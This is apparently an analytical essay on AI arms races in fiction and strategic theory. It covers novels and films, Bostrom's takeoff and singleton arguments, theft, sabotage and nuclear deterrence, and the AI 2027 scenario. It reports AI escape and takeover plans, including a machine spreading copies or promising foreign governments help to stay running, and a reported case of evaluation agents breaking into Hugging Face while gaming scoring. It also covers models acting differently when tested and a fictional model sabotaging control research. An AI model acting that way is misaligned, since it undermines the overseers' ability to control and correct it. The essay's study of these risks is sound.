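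The case for tracing the AI Act back to *Softwar* is weak. Unlike the invasion writers I. F. Clarke describes, who campaigned for a policy, Breton was not promoting one in his novel. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the novel's subject. TIME credits his foresight together with his years in business, and Breton stressed that he already knew the companies as partners, competitors or customers. He also did not sound preoccupied with software bombs. Breton (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, a statement issued in Brussels that June, compared AI to the early motor car, which society learned to regulate after the first accidents, and said it was no time "to press the pause button".

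The UnHerd column uses the novel against Breton, describing *Softwar* as a book in which Americans and Russians decide humanity's fate while Europeans look on. This is a little unfair, since a French sale starts the plot, but the French did not build the machine they sell and do not know that the Americans have tampered with it. Breton resigned from the Commission in September 2024 in a dispute with its president. In December 2025 the US government barred him from the country over another European law he had championed, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

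### The machine loses its core

In *Terminator 2*, destroying one chip and the research based on it was enough to save the world. By *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the weapon had moved onto networks. The US military activates Skynet to destroy a virus spreading through civilian networks, but the virus is Skynet itself. The heroes travel to a mountain bunker to blow up its central computer and find only an old fallout shelter, because Skynet is by then software running on millions of ordinary computers.

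Howard Hendrix's *The Labyrinth Key* (2004), published a year later, is about a race between the United States and China to build a quantum computer. Both expect it to be the ultimate information weapon because it would break the other side's codes and create unbreakable ones. Jaron Kwok, an American investigator, dies mysteriously in Hong Kong, and a recording of the virtual world he died in spreads around the globe. The Americans send another mathematician, Ben Cho, to investigate. Lu Mei-lin, a Hong Kong forensic detective, also investigates the death, under pressure from China's security ministry, which leads the race. Terrorists and secret societies want the technology too. The plot then digresses into memory palaces, the Cabala and the nature of reality.

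The code-breaking computer in *The Labyrinth Key* is interesting mainly because it has to stay secret, unlike the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, which was useless until someone announced it. An enemy who learns that the computer exists will change its codes. Neither government can therefore check the other's progress or reassure the other by revealing its own, so a security dilemma over such a machine would be particularly hard to calm. By the strict definition, though, Hendrix describes a race for a computer, not an AI arms race, and reading all of an opponent's messages would not by itself defeat its army.

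In the backstory of *Newton's Wake* (2004), by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, the war is instead between Europe and the United States. An American army AI that directs weapons becomes self-aware. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems improve AI systems and their capability grows rapidly. MacLeod's characters call this the Hard Rapture, and it kills or absorbs most of humanity. The machines and the people they have absorbed soon become incomprehensible and leave.

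The novel takes place centuries later. Partly dormant war machines remain on Earth, and the surviving humans live elsewhere and make a living from what the departed minds left behind. A family of Scottish gangsters controls a network of wormholes. The heroine is a "combat archaeologist", who digs up alien-seeming technology and shoots at it if it activates. Nobody in the book cares much whether America or Europe was ahead on the day it happened. Like Lem's Golem, MacLeod's machines had interests other than winning a war, but unlike Golem, they hurt people as they left.

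### A war with China, and then a race with everybody

*2034* (2021) is the best-known recent novel of war between the United States and China, and it contains no superintelligence. Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine, wrote it with James Stavridis, a retired admiral who commanded NATO's forces in Europe. In the opening chapters, a Chinese cyberattack cuts off the communications of a group of American destroyers in the South China Sea, and Chinese warships then sink most of them. On the same day, Iran takes control of an American F-35 fighter in flight and brings it down with the pilot on board. Modern ships and aircraft that lose their network are worse than old ones, so the Americans prepare a squadron of old jets with the networked electronics removed.

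The war then turns nuclear. China destroys San Diego and Galveston, and the United States bombs Chinese cities, including Shanghai. Cyberwar decides only the first battle in *2034*. After that, each government has been blinded or has lost its ships, and it turns to a weapon that still works. The book meets Clarke's requirement for an effective warning because readers can trace the defeat to a present policy, the habit of connecting everything to networks.

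In the sequel, *2054* (2024), the United States is close to civil war between parties called Dreamers and Truthers when President Ángel Castro collapses during a speech and dies. Somebody may have killed him by using computer code to edit his genes remotely. The trail leads to a race for the Singularity, by which Ackerman and Stavridis mean a merging of people with technology, and to a fictional version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is supposedly living in Brazil. Kirkus Reviews notes that neither the United States nor China still dominates the world after the earlier war. The sequel thus adds a race for something like superintelligence, which was absent from the first novel's US-China war, but the race is not mainly between those two countries.

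Kirkus Reviews thought the sequel a spirited attempt that failed to make its threat convincing, whereas the danger to millions of lives in *2034* had been brutally clear. Part of the trouble may be that readers can picture San Diego after a bomb but find it harder to fear the merging of humanity with technology, particularly when some of the characters want it.

### Software with a human being inside

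The American animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023), which Craig Silverstein adapted from stories by Ken Liu, depicts something very close to a full arms race, although its machines are uploaded human minds. A scan that destroys the brain turns a dying or murdered person into an "uploaded intelligence", which can think at great speed and break into almost any system. Companies develop the technique first and use the uploads as unpaid staff, periodically wiping their memories to keep them working. Vinod Chanda, an Indian engineer whose boss had him killed and uploaded, escapes, takes revenge, and sends the blueprints to institutions around the world because he wants others like him and hopes to guide them.

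Governments build their own uploads, and by the second season the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel and Iran all have at least one and use them to attack one another. China's team consists of a former political prisoner, the warden of his prison and a military commissar. Every upload has a flaw that wears away its mind as it uses its power, and the governments hide this from the uploads fighting for them. The uploads need a cure more than they need any victory. Several help each other across national lines to get one, and Britain's upload is in love with Iran's.

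*Pantheon* is also unusually clear about where its software runs. The uploads can go anywhere on the network, but unlike Skynet in *Terminator 3*, they need so much hardware that each is still tied to servers in a particular building, which their enemies keep finding. After a company destroys the servers of one upload, David Kim, his family's allies have to buy new ones and put them in the basement. Chanda kills another upload by firing a missile at her servers.

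Safe Surf, the most dangerous machine in the series, begins like the Mailman as a way to protect the network. To get the internet running again after the uploads wreck it, the American government turns a program for tracking them into a weapon. Safe Surf kills the Russian upload first. The government then adds AI to it, despite the misgivings of Peter Waxman, who made the original tracker. Two decades later Safe Surf has become sentient, and after a fanatic releases it, it kills people all over the world. It asks the uploads whether it may live among them, and they refuse. A dying upload named Caspian persuades it to leave for space and learn something.

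### The key to the Entity

In the two most recent *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the AI already exists and governments compete to own it. The Entity began as an American cyberweapon for infiltrating and sabotaging foreign systems. The Americans planted it on a Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*, where it became self-aware, tricked the crew into firing a torpedo and turned the torpedo back on them. It has since entered most of the world's intelligence networks. In one scene, rows of American officials retype secret files on paper because they can no longer trust anything on a screen.

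The Entity's original source code is in the sunken submarine, inside a device that opens with a two-part key. Whoever has the code can control or destroy the Entity, so every major power wants the key. The American agent Ethan Hunt wants it so that he can destroy the Entity. President Biden watched the first of the two films at Camp David in 2023. The states are competing to find an existing program rather than speeding up their own research, so the contest does not meet the definition of an AI arms race. The plot depends on there being only one Entity, with its source code in one place, and it never really explains why a government that wrote such a program once could not write another.

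The second film goes back to missiles. The Entity takes over the nuclear arsenals one country at a time until only the American one is left, and the president's advisers press her to strike the others before the Entity can use them. Their reasoning is familiar from the Cold War, except that the foreign governments no longer control the weapons and would be destroyed for something they had not decided. She takes the American arsenal offline instead, and Hunt's team traps the Entity in a small storage device. In "True Names", *Pantheon* and this film, software still needs nuclear warheads to threaten the whole world, so the move to networks has changed how the machine gains control of the weapons more than what happens afterward.

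Max Harms's novel *Red Heart* (2025) follows a spy inside a secret Chinese programme to build a machine as capable as people. Harms works on the control of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The online forecast *AI 2027*, from the same year, follows its own US-China race mainly from inside an American company. *Red Heart* is largely about corrigibility, a technical term for an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or switch it off, which Colossus lacked. A perfectly corrigible machine would not turn on the side that won the race, but it would matter more who operated it, because it would obey a tyrant as readily as anyone else. The Chinese setting makes an American reader see this problem sooner, though a Chinese reader could presumably raise it about Washington.

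### The same material in China and Japan

Liu Cixin, who later wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, wrote the novel "China 2185" in 1989, and it reached readers online without formal publication. A young engineer enters Mao Zedong's mausoleum in Beijing, scans his brain and brings him back as a digital mind, along with several other dead people. One of these minds makes an enormous number of copies of itself, founds a republic inside the network and comes into conflict with the government. The rebel is an ordinary old man, although Mao is the obvious suspect. The government ends the uprising by cutting off the network, and the republic, whose digital citizens live much faster than humans, is over within hours.

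The conflict is between a state and its own dead, so there is no race and no foreign rival. The network takeover is as complete as any in Vinge, and removing the hardware is an equally complete remedy. A government willing to shut down its own network could stop the Entity the same way, though nobody at the CIA seems to have thought of this. The shutdown would do much more harm to a modern country than it does to Liu's.

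Han Song's *2066: Red Star Over America* (2000) is set after the United States has lost its rivalry with China. Following a series of economic and political disasters, the United States is falling into a second civil war. A Chinese Go prodigy travels there for a competition, gets caught up in the fighting, and has many adventures before he can go home. China has become rich and contented under Amando, an intelligence that plans its citizens' lives and looks after their happiness.

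Nobody in the novel races to build Amando, and America ruins itself rather than being defeated by it. Then Martians arrive and Amando fails. China becomes a "Land of Promise", a phrase that can also mean a cemetery, and the narrator looks back from 2126, when human civilisation on Earth is gone. A reader could take *2066* as a reply to stories in which one machine wins the war, because a country that depends on one machine for everything can lose everything when it stops, even if no human enemy attacks.

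In Frant Gwo's film *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), a prequel based loosely on a story by Liu, the Sun is dying and the world's governments agree to push the Earth out of the solar system with thousands of giant engines. The bitterest dispute is over whether to survive by uploading minds into computers instead, and supporters of uploading attack the project. When the Moon becomes a danger, the nuclear powers pool their warheads to blow it up. They do so by agreement, unlike in *Colossus*, where the machines bring the two arsenals under one command by taking them hostage.

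The film still has an ominous computer, a quantum machine called 550W, which helps run the engines and takes the name MOSS, its model number read upside down. At the end, it reveals that it helped cause several of the disasters that people had blamed on each other or on bad luck. MOSS is as manipulative as any American machine, but it gained its position through cooperation between states rather than a race.

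Two Japanese works, one earlier and one later, are closer to the American stories. In the earlier one, Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), the hacker known as the Puppet Master turns out to be Project 2501, a program that the Japanese Foreign Ministry used for espionage and political manipulation. It became self-aware while moving through the networks, and it asks for political asylum. The ministry wants it back, mostly to avoid embarrassment. Like the Entity, the program began as a government spying tool, but it wants to live and reproduce, and at the end it merges with a police officer whose body is already almost entirely artificial.

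*Terminator Zero* (2024) is only partly Japanese. Production I.G, the studio that animated *Ghost in the Shell*, made it for Netflix, but its creator and writer, Mattson Tomlin, is American. In Tokyo in 1997, the scientist Malcolm Lee knows that Skynet is about to attack and has built a second AI, Kokoro, to oppose it. He must decide whether to switch it on, and Kokoro must decide whether people are worth protecting, so they argue at length while killers from the future close in. Fear of an enemy machine drives this race against a deadline, but the builder is one man who doesn't consult the Japanese government, and the enemy is Skynet rather than a rival country.

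None of these works has two governments racing each other to build a superintelligence, but they are too few to show much about China or Japan, and a different selection could give a different answer. Liu Cixin has written about electronic warfare between great powers. In his story "Full-Spectrum Barrage Jamming", Russia is losing to NATO's superior electronics until a Russian spacecraft dives into the Sun, setting off a storm that blocks both sides' communications. He wrote another version with China in Russia's place. Ken Liu, whose stories gave *Pantheon* its arms race of uploads, was born in China, writes in English in the United States, and translated *The Three-Body Problem*.

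## How does one machine win the war in these stories, and could it?

One machine wins the war in these stories in two ways. In head-start stories, the first machine to awaken wins everything, and a rival a month behind has no chance. In last-copy stories, a machine that has lost nearly everything can restart the fight from one copy on one processor, so its enemies must destroy every copy to win.

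The head start explains why everyone is in a hurry. If second place is worth nothing, a government will be reluctant to spend a month checking its machine and will distrust any rival who proposes to slow down. But the famous works rarely show one machine beating another through a head start. Colossus and Guardian are ready at almost the same time, and the Entity has no competitor.

The last surviving copy of an AI is mostly a device for a good ending. In the final episode of *Person of Interest* (2016), a virus wipes two opposed AIs off the world's networks, but a copy of the hostile one escapes to a satellite. The heroes have to send a copy of their own machine up after it, and for a few minutes the future of humanity depends on the computer in that one satellite.

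The two forms are hard to combine in one story. If a machine can come back from one hidden processor, the first machine to awaken can never be sure that it has beaten its rival, however early it started.

A machine that needs a building full of specialised chips might leave a copy of itself on one ordinary computer, but the copy would run extremely slowly there, if at all. That is how Vinge's warlocks beat DON.MAC without finding all his copies. In a realistic story, somebody would have to supply the hardware before a surviving copy could do much.

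*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do, or persuade people to leave it switched on. "Easily" seems too strong, because an advanced AI, unlike a virus, is not a small program that runs on almost any computer. The paper also quotes a shrewder plan from Lukas Gloor's 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The machine sends its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world. Those governments own power stations and computers, and they would have a reason to keep the copy running.

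### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom gave the most serious version of the head-start argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, a project gets ahead of its competitors and its machine goes through an intelligence explosion. The lead then becomes a decisive strategic advantage, which the project, or the machine itself, uses to form a singleton.

The argument doesn't require an unusual lead. Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategic technologies. The gap was about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The side that was behind was afraid, knew the technology could be built, and often had help from spies and published research.

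None of those leads let one superpower shut the other out, so a decisive lead would have to come from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the design effort that goes into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At a point he calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next one.

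His best example begins with a system that doubles in capability every 18 months while outside effort stays constant, roughly as computers and their software have done. Steady doubling under constant effort implies that the system gets easier to improve as it improves. Bostrom then adds the system's own effort:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Here I is the system's capability, dI/dt is its growth rate, and c is the effort from outside. The bracket is the total effort, and the last I reflects the falling difficulty. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity. Bostrom says the real curve would flatten before that, as the machine approached physical limits, and he offers the calculation only as an illustration.

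It does show how a small lead could grow even if nobody slows the rival down. If the rival follows the same curve three months behind, the leader is about 24 per cent more capable at the crossover. By the time the leader has reached a thousand times its crossover level, the rival, still three months behind, is at about eight times that level.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that improvement gets easier. If difficulty instead rises in proportion to capability, the same reasoning gives roughly linear growth and no explosion. Bostrom accepts that nobody knows how difficulty changes with capability near human level. He adds that the first machine to reach that level may need supercomputers that its owners could not cheaply multiply, so he does not rule out slow growth.

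KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online reading group through this chapter and explained the doubt by comparing intelligence to money. Investors also use what they have to get more of it, yet people expect their wealth to grow at a steady rate, so why should intelligence be different? One participant answered that modern growth looks steady to people in a modern economy but would look like an explosion to anyone from a premodern one. That reply is fair, but it also weakens the plot, because an explosion that many countries go through together over decades produces no winner.

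More recent evidence is more about the effort going into building AI than about the difficulty of the work. Rendall and his co-authors think the world is arguably seeing the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because AI coding agents have become so important in building AI. Such agents plainly add to the effort, but the next advance could still be getting harder to find even as programmers write code much faster.

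Even growth that takes a year could be fast enough. Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead whose machine needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to become a strong superintelligence. The machine reaches that level three months before its competitor reaches the crossover, which gives the owners, or the machine, three months to disable the other project for good.

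The last step is the most demanding. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence or supremacy and can control the main features of its territory, including taxes and land allocation. By this test, a machine with one enemy copy still hidden on a single processor is a singleton only if it could stop that copy from ever becoming dangerous.

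Military writers have used "singleton" more loosely. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, suggests that an AI singleton might free humanity from war, or else start a catastrophic war between those who have one and those still trying to build one. If the builders could win that war, the other side does not yet have a singleton in Bostrom's sense, only a strong machine and an enemy, as the Americans had when they switched on Colossus.

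### How much is a lead worth?

The plot works only if capability doubles fast enough to turn a short lead into a large advantage. If two projects each double their machine's capability every T weeks, and one is L weeks ahead, the leader's machine is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the other. With a lead of 13 weeks, or about three months, that ratio is about 1.7 if capability doubles every 17 weeks and 8,192 if it doubles every week.

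A good general or a larger army might cancel an advantage of a factor of 1.7, but might not cancel one of 8,192. The rivals in these stories are usually closely matched, so the plot depends on growth speeding up before the rival catches up or steals the machine.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a project could gain a decisive advantage more slowly, without a sudden jump. He called this one argument among many and, after criticism, promised an improved version. The formula partly supports him. At one doubling every 17 weeks, a four-year lead gives a ratio of about 4,800. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for roughly four years, so such a lead is possible, but a story about a rival four years behind would not feel much like a race.

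The formula also doesn't specify what capability the ratio measures, and a machine that designs chips 8,192 times as well does not have 8,192 times as many soldiers. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the 2014 discussion, wrote that a 10,000-fold increase in productivity would still give a team with a billion-dollar budget only a modest share of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Even the fast case in the example falls between his two figures, although a government would start with far more than a billion dollars.

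Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a machine could take over the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others created it, instead of out-producing the world. Christiano thought a very successful company was more likely to have its property seized by force than to start seizing other people's. He accepted that very fast change could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the change surprised everyone. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

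A win that depends on surprise is hard to achieve in a race, because the competing governments watch each other. Jones could keep both projects in *Colossus* secret, but a real machine that uses a power station's output would be difficult to hide.

People who believe one machine could win a war outright often compare such a victory to the Spanish conquest of America. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, quotes a report that says the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Earlier, in KatjaGrace's reading group, one member pointed out that a few hundred men had conquered an empire without reinforcement, and that this happened twice, under Cortés and Pizarro. Others replied that the Spaniards had taken the enemy's leaders hostage, unknowingly brought diseases to which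 they were immune, and gained large numbers of local rebels as allies.

Several years later, Kokotajlo reversed the last of these points. He wrote that a machine could have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the machine advising one of them. This is a better story than most of the films, but the machine no longer beats everybody by itself. Armies do the fighting, and a faction that wins with a machine's advice may still want to keep it under guard.

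The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is a closer comparison, because the weapon was new, the rival was known and the lead was long. Bostrom thinks the United States may have been able to use the monopoly to create a singleton by threatening to bomb any Soviet nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for a first strike or the threat of one. The United States instead proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and Stalin refused.

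It isn't clear that force would have worked against the Soviet Union. In the reading group, the commenter Lumifer noted that the country had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. Counterfactuals like this don't prove much, but the United States did not take over the world during the four years when it alone had the atomic bomb, the only time a state has had a weapon that looked decisive to itself for that long.

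Bostrom answers that people hold back for reasons a machine may lack. Governments rarely gamble everything on a small chance of a huge gain, they have moral qualms, and any group of conspirators has to fear that some of its members will plot against the rest. A single AI with no fear of loss and no fellow conspirators might go ahead. If so, a singleton is most dangerous when the machine has aims of its own, and a government that builds one to win is the party most likely to regret building it.

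### Stealing the machine or wrecking it

A lead in software is more vulnerable to theft than a lead in bombs, because a thief can take the entire weapon in one night. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, cites a RAND study that found the leading AI companies years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state hackers. Intruders reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google. Brundage concludes that, by default, other states will not be far behind the United States. Their main limit will be the computing power they have to adapt and run what they steal.

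Writers on the other side of the argument accept much of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. He also says China has a clear path to being competitive unless American labs drastically improve their security.

Theft matters less the faster the machine improves. Suppose spies need four weeks to copy a system and get it running. If capability doubles every 17 weeks, the original will be about 18 per cent better than the stolen copy. If it doubles every week, the original will be 16 times better. An AI project might also become harder to rob as machines replaced its staff, since Bostrom points out that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. Espionage is therefore a strong objection to one machine winning outright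 if growth is gradual, but a weak one if growth is explosive. Even then, thieves who copied the system just before its explosive growth began could get similar growth from their copy.

A rival that cannot steal the machine might try to destroy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states would respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and possibly going on to bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope this threat will deter every country from making such a bid, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

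*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the reasoning into premises. The first is that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, so that either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. If Chinese leaders do not believe this, they have little reason to risk an attack.

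Chinese leaders may well doubt that the first country to build an advanced AI would win. In the Perry World House collection, the strategist Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans build it first and then copy them, expecting to make better use of the technology. Bombing the American laboratories would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a machine owned by an American company.

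Rendall and colleagues also argue that cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and that attacking data centres would mean one nuclear power bombing another over something that looked harmless. Policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to go to war over it. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might still take the risk, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba, if a rival's machine were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. If the explosion were fast, they would by then have very little time left to act.

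So sabotage is unlikely while a knockout win looks improbable, and becomes likely once people start to believe such a win is possible. Stories about AI arms races seldom include this middle stage, when the leading project is the most powerful thing in the world but is still housed in a large building that cannot be moved. *Pantheon* comes closest, with its hunts for servers.

### The warheads that are left

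Even if nobody steals or destroys the machine, its owner still faces countries with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that AI is unlikely to let anyone conquer such a country. His argument also covers superintelligence, which he includes under the term artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Fearon notes that a state can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which size and skill usually decide, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. To remove that leverage, a machine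 would have to destroy practically all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop practically all of them from reaching their targets.

Destroying them means finding submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and buried stockpiles and hitting them all at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the operation. Fearon argues that no machine, however clever, could reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would have no data. The enemy can also add decoys. If AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea he credits to Andrew Lim. A general can hide his plan of attack by choosing it with a coin toss in a closed room, and no intelligence could predict the result without information it has no way to get.

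A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a state could hide small nuclear devices in the same shipments. Fearon considers the reply that the machine would detect all of these too, but he seems sceptical.

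The fictional machines usually attack through the network, and Fearon's answer is partly to disconnect equipment from it. Governments already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks and could be stricter about it. Where they have to communicate by radio, they could combine strong encryption with random code tables on paper. Crews could also program missiles before launch so that they needed no further contact. This would keep hackers out but is dangerous, as Fearon concedes with a reference to *Dr. Strangelove*. If a cyberattack cut a country's command links, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to bomb the country or overthrow its government before the links came back.

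He is also doubtful about speed. Even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through factories, training and many small decisions by people who disagree with one another. A machine that defeats its enemy within hours of awakening therefore has to use existing weapons, which is probably why fictional machines take over arsenals and networks rather than ordering new equipment.

Fearon's argument has some gaps, most of which he acknowledges. Near-universal mind control would defeat all his precautions. One side might be able to find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's, which could make its conventional forces far stronger for a time, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. AI could also help an attacker take disputed or less vital territory, or defeat a country that, like most, has no nuclear weapons. A state could therefore gain a great deal from a lead in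 AI without coming close to being a singleton.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that Fearon dismisses superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, although a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They borrow a comparison between people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them and gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon had anticipated this objection. He compares such arguments to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go along. If a machine can do anything, no defence is worth discussing. Racing to build it would also make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

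Fearon has the stronger argument as long as the enemy is a state. The gorilla example is a useful warning against certainty, but it gives a government no reason to think that a particular submarine is in danger. Fearon's case is much weaker if the machine has aims of its own, a problem on which he says he has no considered view. A government fears retaliation because it has cities to lose, but Colossus and Skynet have none, so the threat of nuclear retaliation does not restrain them.

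LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes the dilemma that the nuclear objection creates for governments. If advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AI threatens deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins. In either case, coming first is less valuable than the stories suggest. A leader could still prefer to hold the dangerous machine rather than let a rival have it. The two cases can also overlap, because AI may improve a country's chances of a successful first strike without guaranteeing one. Fearon expects the other side to respond with new weapons and new hiding places, though he admits this would be costly and possibly dangerous.

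### Machines that break into networks

Writers disagree about whether cyberattacks that fall short of a knockout make war more or less likely. Fearon thinks that widespread hacking might slightly favour peace. A commander who cannot tell whether the enemy is inside his systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation, and when something fails he won't know whether to blame sabotage or a fault of his own. Rendall and his co-authors fear that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, so that both sides expect to win. The two arguments differ on whether leaders would suspect a breach. The Americans in *2034* don't suspect one until they lose their destroyers.

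Brundage describes the danger of what he calls a flash war, after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone understands what is happening. This can happen without either side winning. It resembles the hours of fighting in the stories, except that neither machine has awakened or is trying to take over the world.

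In 2026, real AI agents accessed computer systems they were not supposed to. In the best-known case, in July, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents took part. Their activity seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite this and related reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

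The OpenAI agents had been given the task of hacking, and they pursued a good result by means that nobody had authorised. They did not awaken as AM and the Puppet Master do. There were also hundreds of them, whereas victory in these stories depends on a single machine. And breaking into a company is much easier than disabling a nuclear state whose most important equipment is off the network.

The incidents undermine the older stories' reassuring assumption that people would be safe as long as the machine stayed dormant. Rendall and his co-authors add that advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so a government could activate a machine after reassuring test results and still not know how it would act in a war. The fictional machine most like the agents at Hugging Face is WOPR in *WarGames*, which also pursued a task without hostility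 towards anyone.

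## When is a forecast of an AI race also fiction?

Some people who think a short lead in AI could decide everything have written their argument as a story. *Scenario fiction* is a forecast told as a story, with dated events and characters, and offered as a possible future. *Useful fiction* is a story that an armed force or an institute commissions to convey research about future war. Writers in both forms use scenes, invented names and suspense, as novelists do, but they want readers to judge the contents as analysis. Readers don't fault *Colossus* because the computers of 1966 were too weak to do what Jones describes, but a forecaster who gets the computers wrong has failed, however good the scenes are.

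The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published online in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden jump. In 2021 he wrote another scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, but this is not an independent assessment, because the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*. The post lists some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not come.

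### How its authors wrote *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, another author, described the work in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. He and Kokotajlo began in early 2024, and Lifland wrote the first draft. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Romeo Dean worked part-time, forecasting computing power and security. Alexander spent far less time on it than the others but rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks the rewriting contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

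Lifland says the team made some of the website's numerical forecasts before writing the story and based the story on them. The computing figures came early and went into the text more or less unchanged. For the machine's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, and how fast it would then improve, came later and mostly explain the team's reasoning. By then, moving the plot to 2028 or doubling its speed would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they changed little.

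The year in the title was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the writing started, meaning he thought AI able to match people at nearly all work was as likely to arrive before that date as after it. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. All the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, so the title was defensible, but a forecaster working only in a spreadsheet could easily have updated the date.

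Lifland also describes a problem that forecasters have and novelists don't. A forecast can become unrealistic if its writer always chooses the most likely outcome. If each month has a 3 per cent chance of an extraordinary event, that writer will never include one, but the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. A realistic scenario therefore has to include some individually unlikely events, and critics can call each one far-fetched. Lifland suspects that the team included too few.

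### Two endings

AI 2027 invents an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. DeepCent starts well behind. In early 2027, when OpenBrain's systems can do nearly all of its programming, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. AI 2027 calls it a toss-up whether to have China steal later models too.

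The theft cuts China's lag to a few months. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because the Chinese have cut much of their computing off from outside networks. Each side hurries because it fears the other, so the story meets the strict definition of an AI arms race, unlike most of the novels and films. An intelligence explosion takes OpenBrain from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year.

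Researchers at the company find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. Someone resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, and the reader chooses which outcome to follow.

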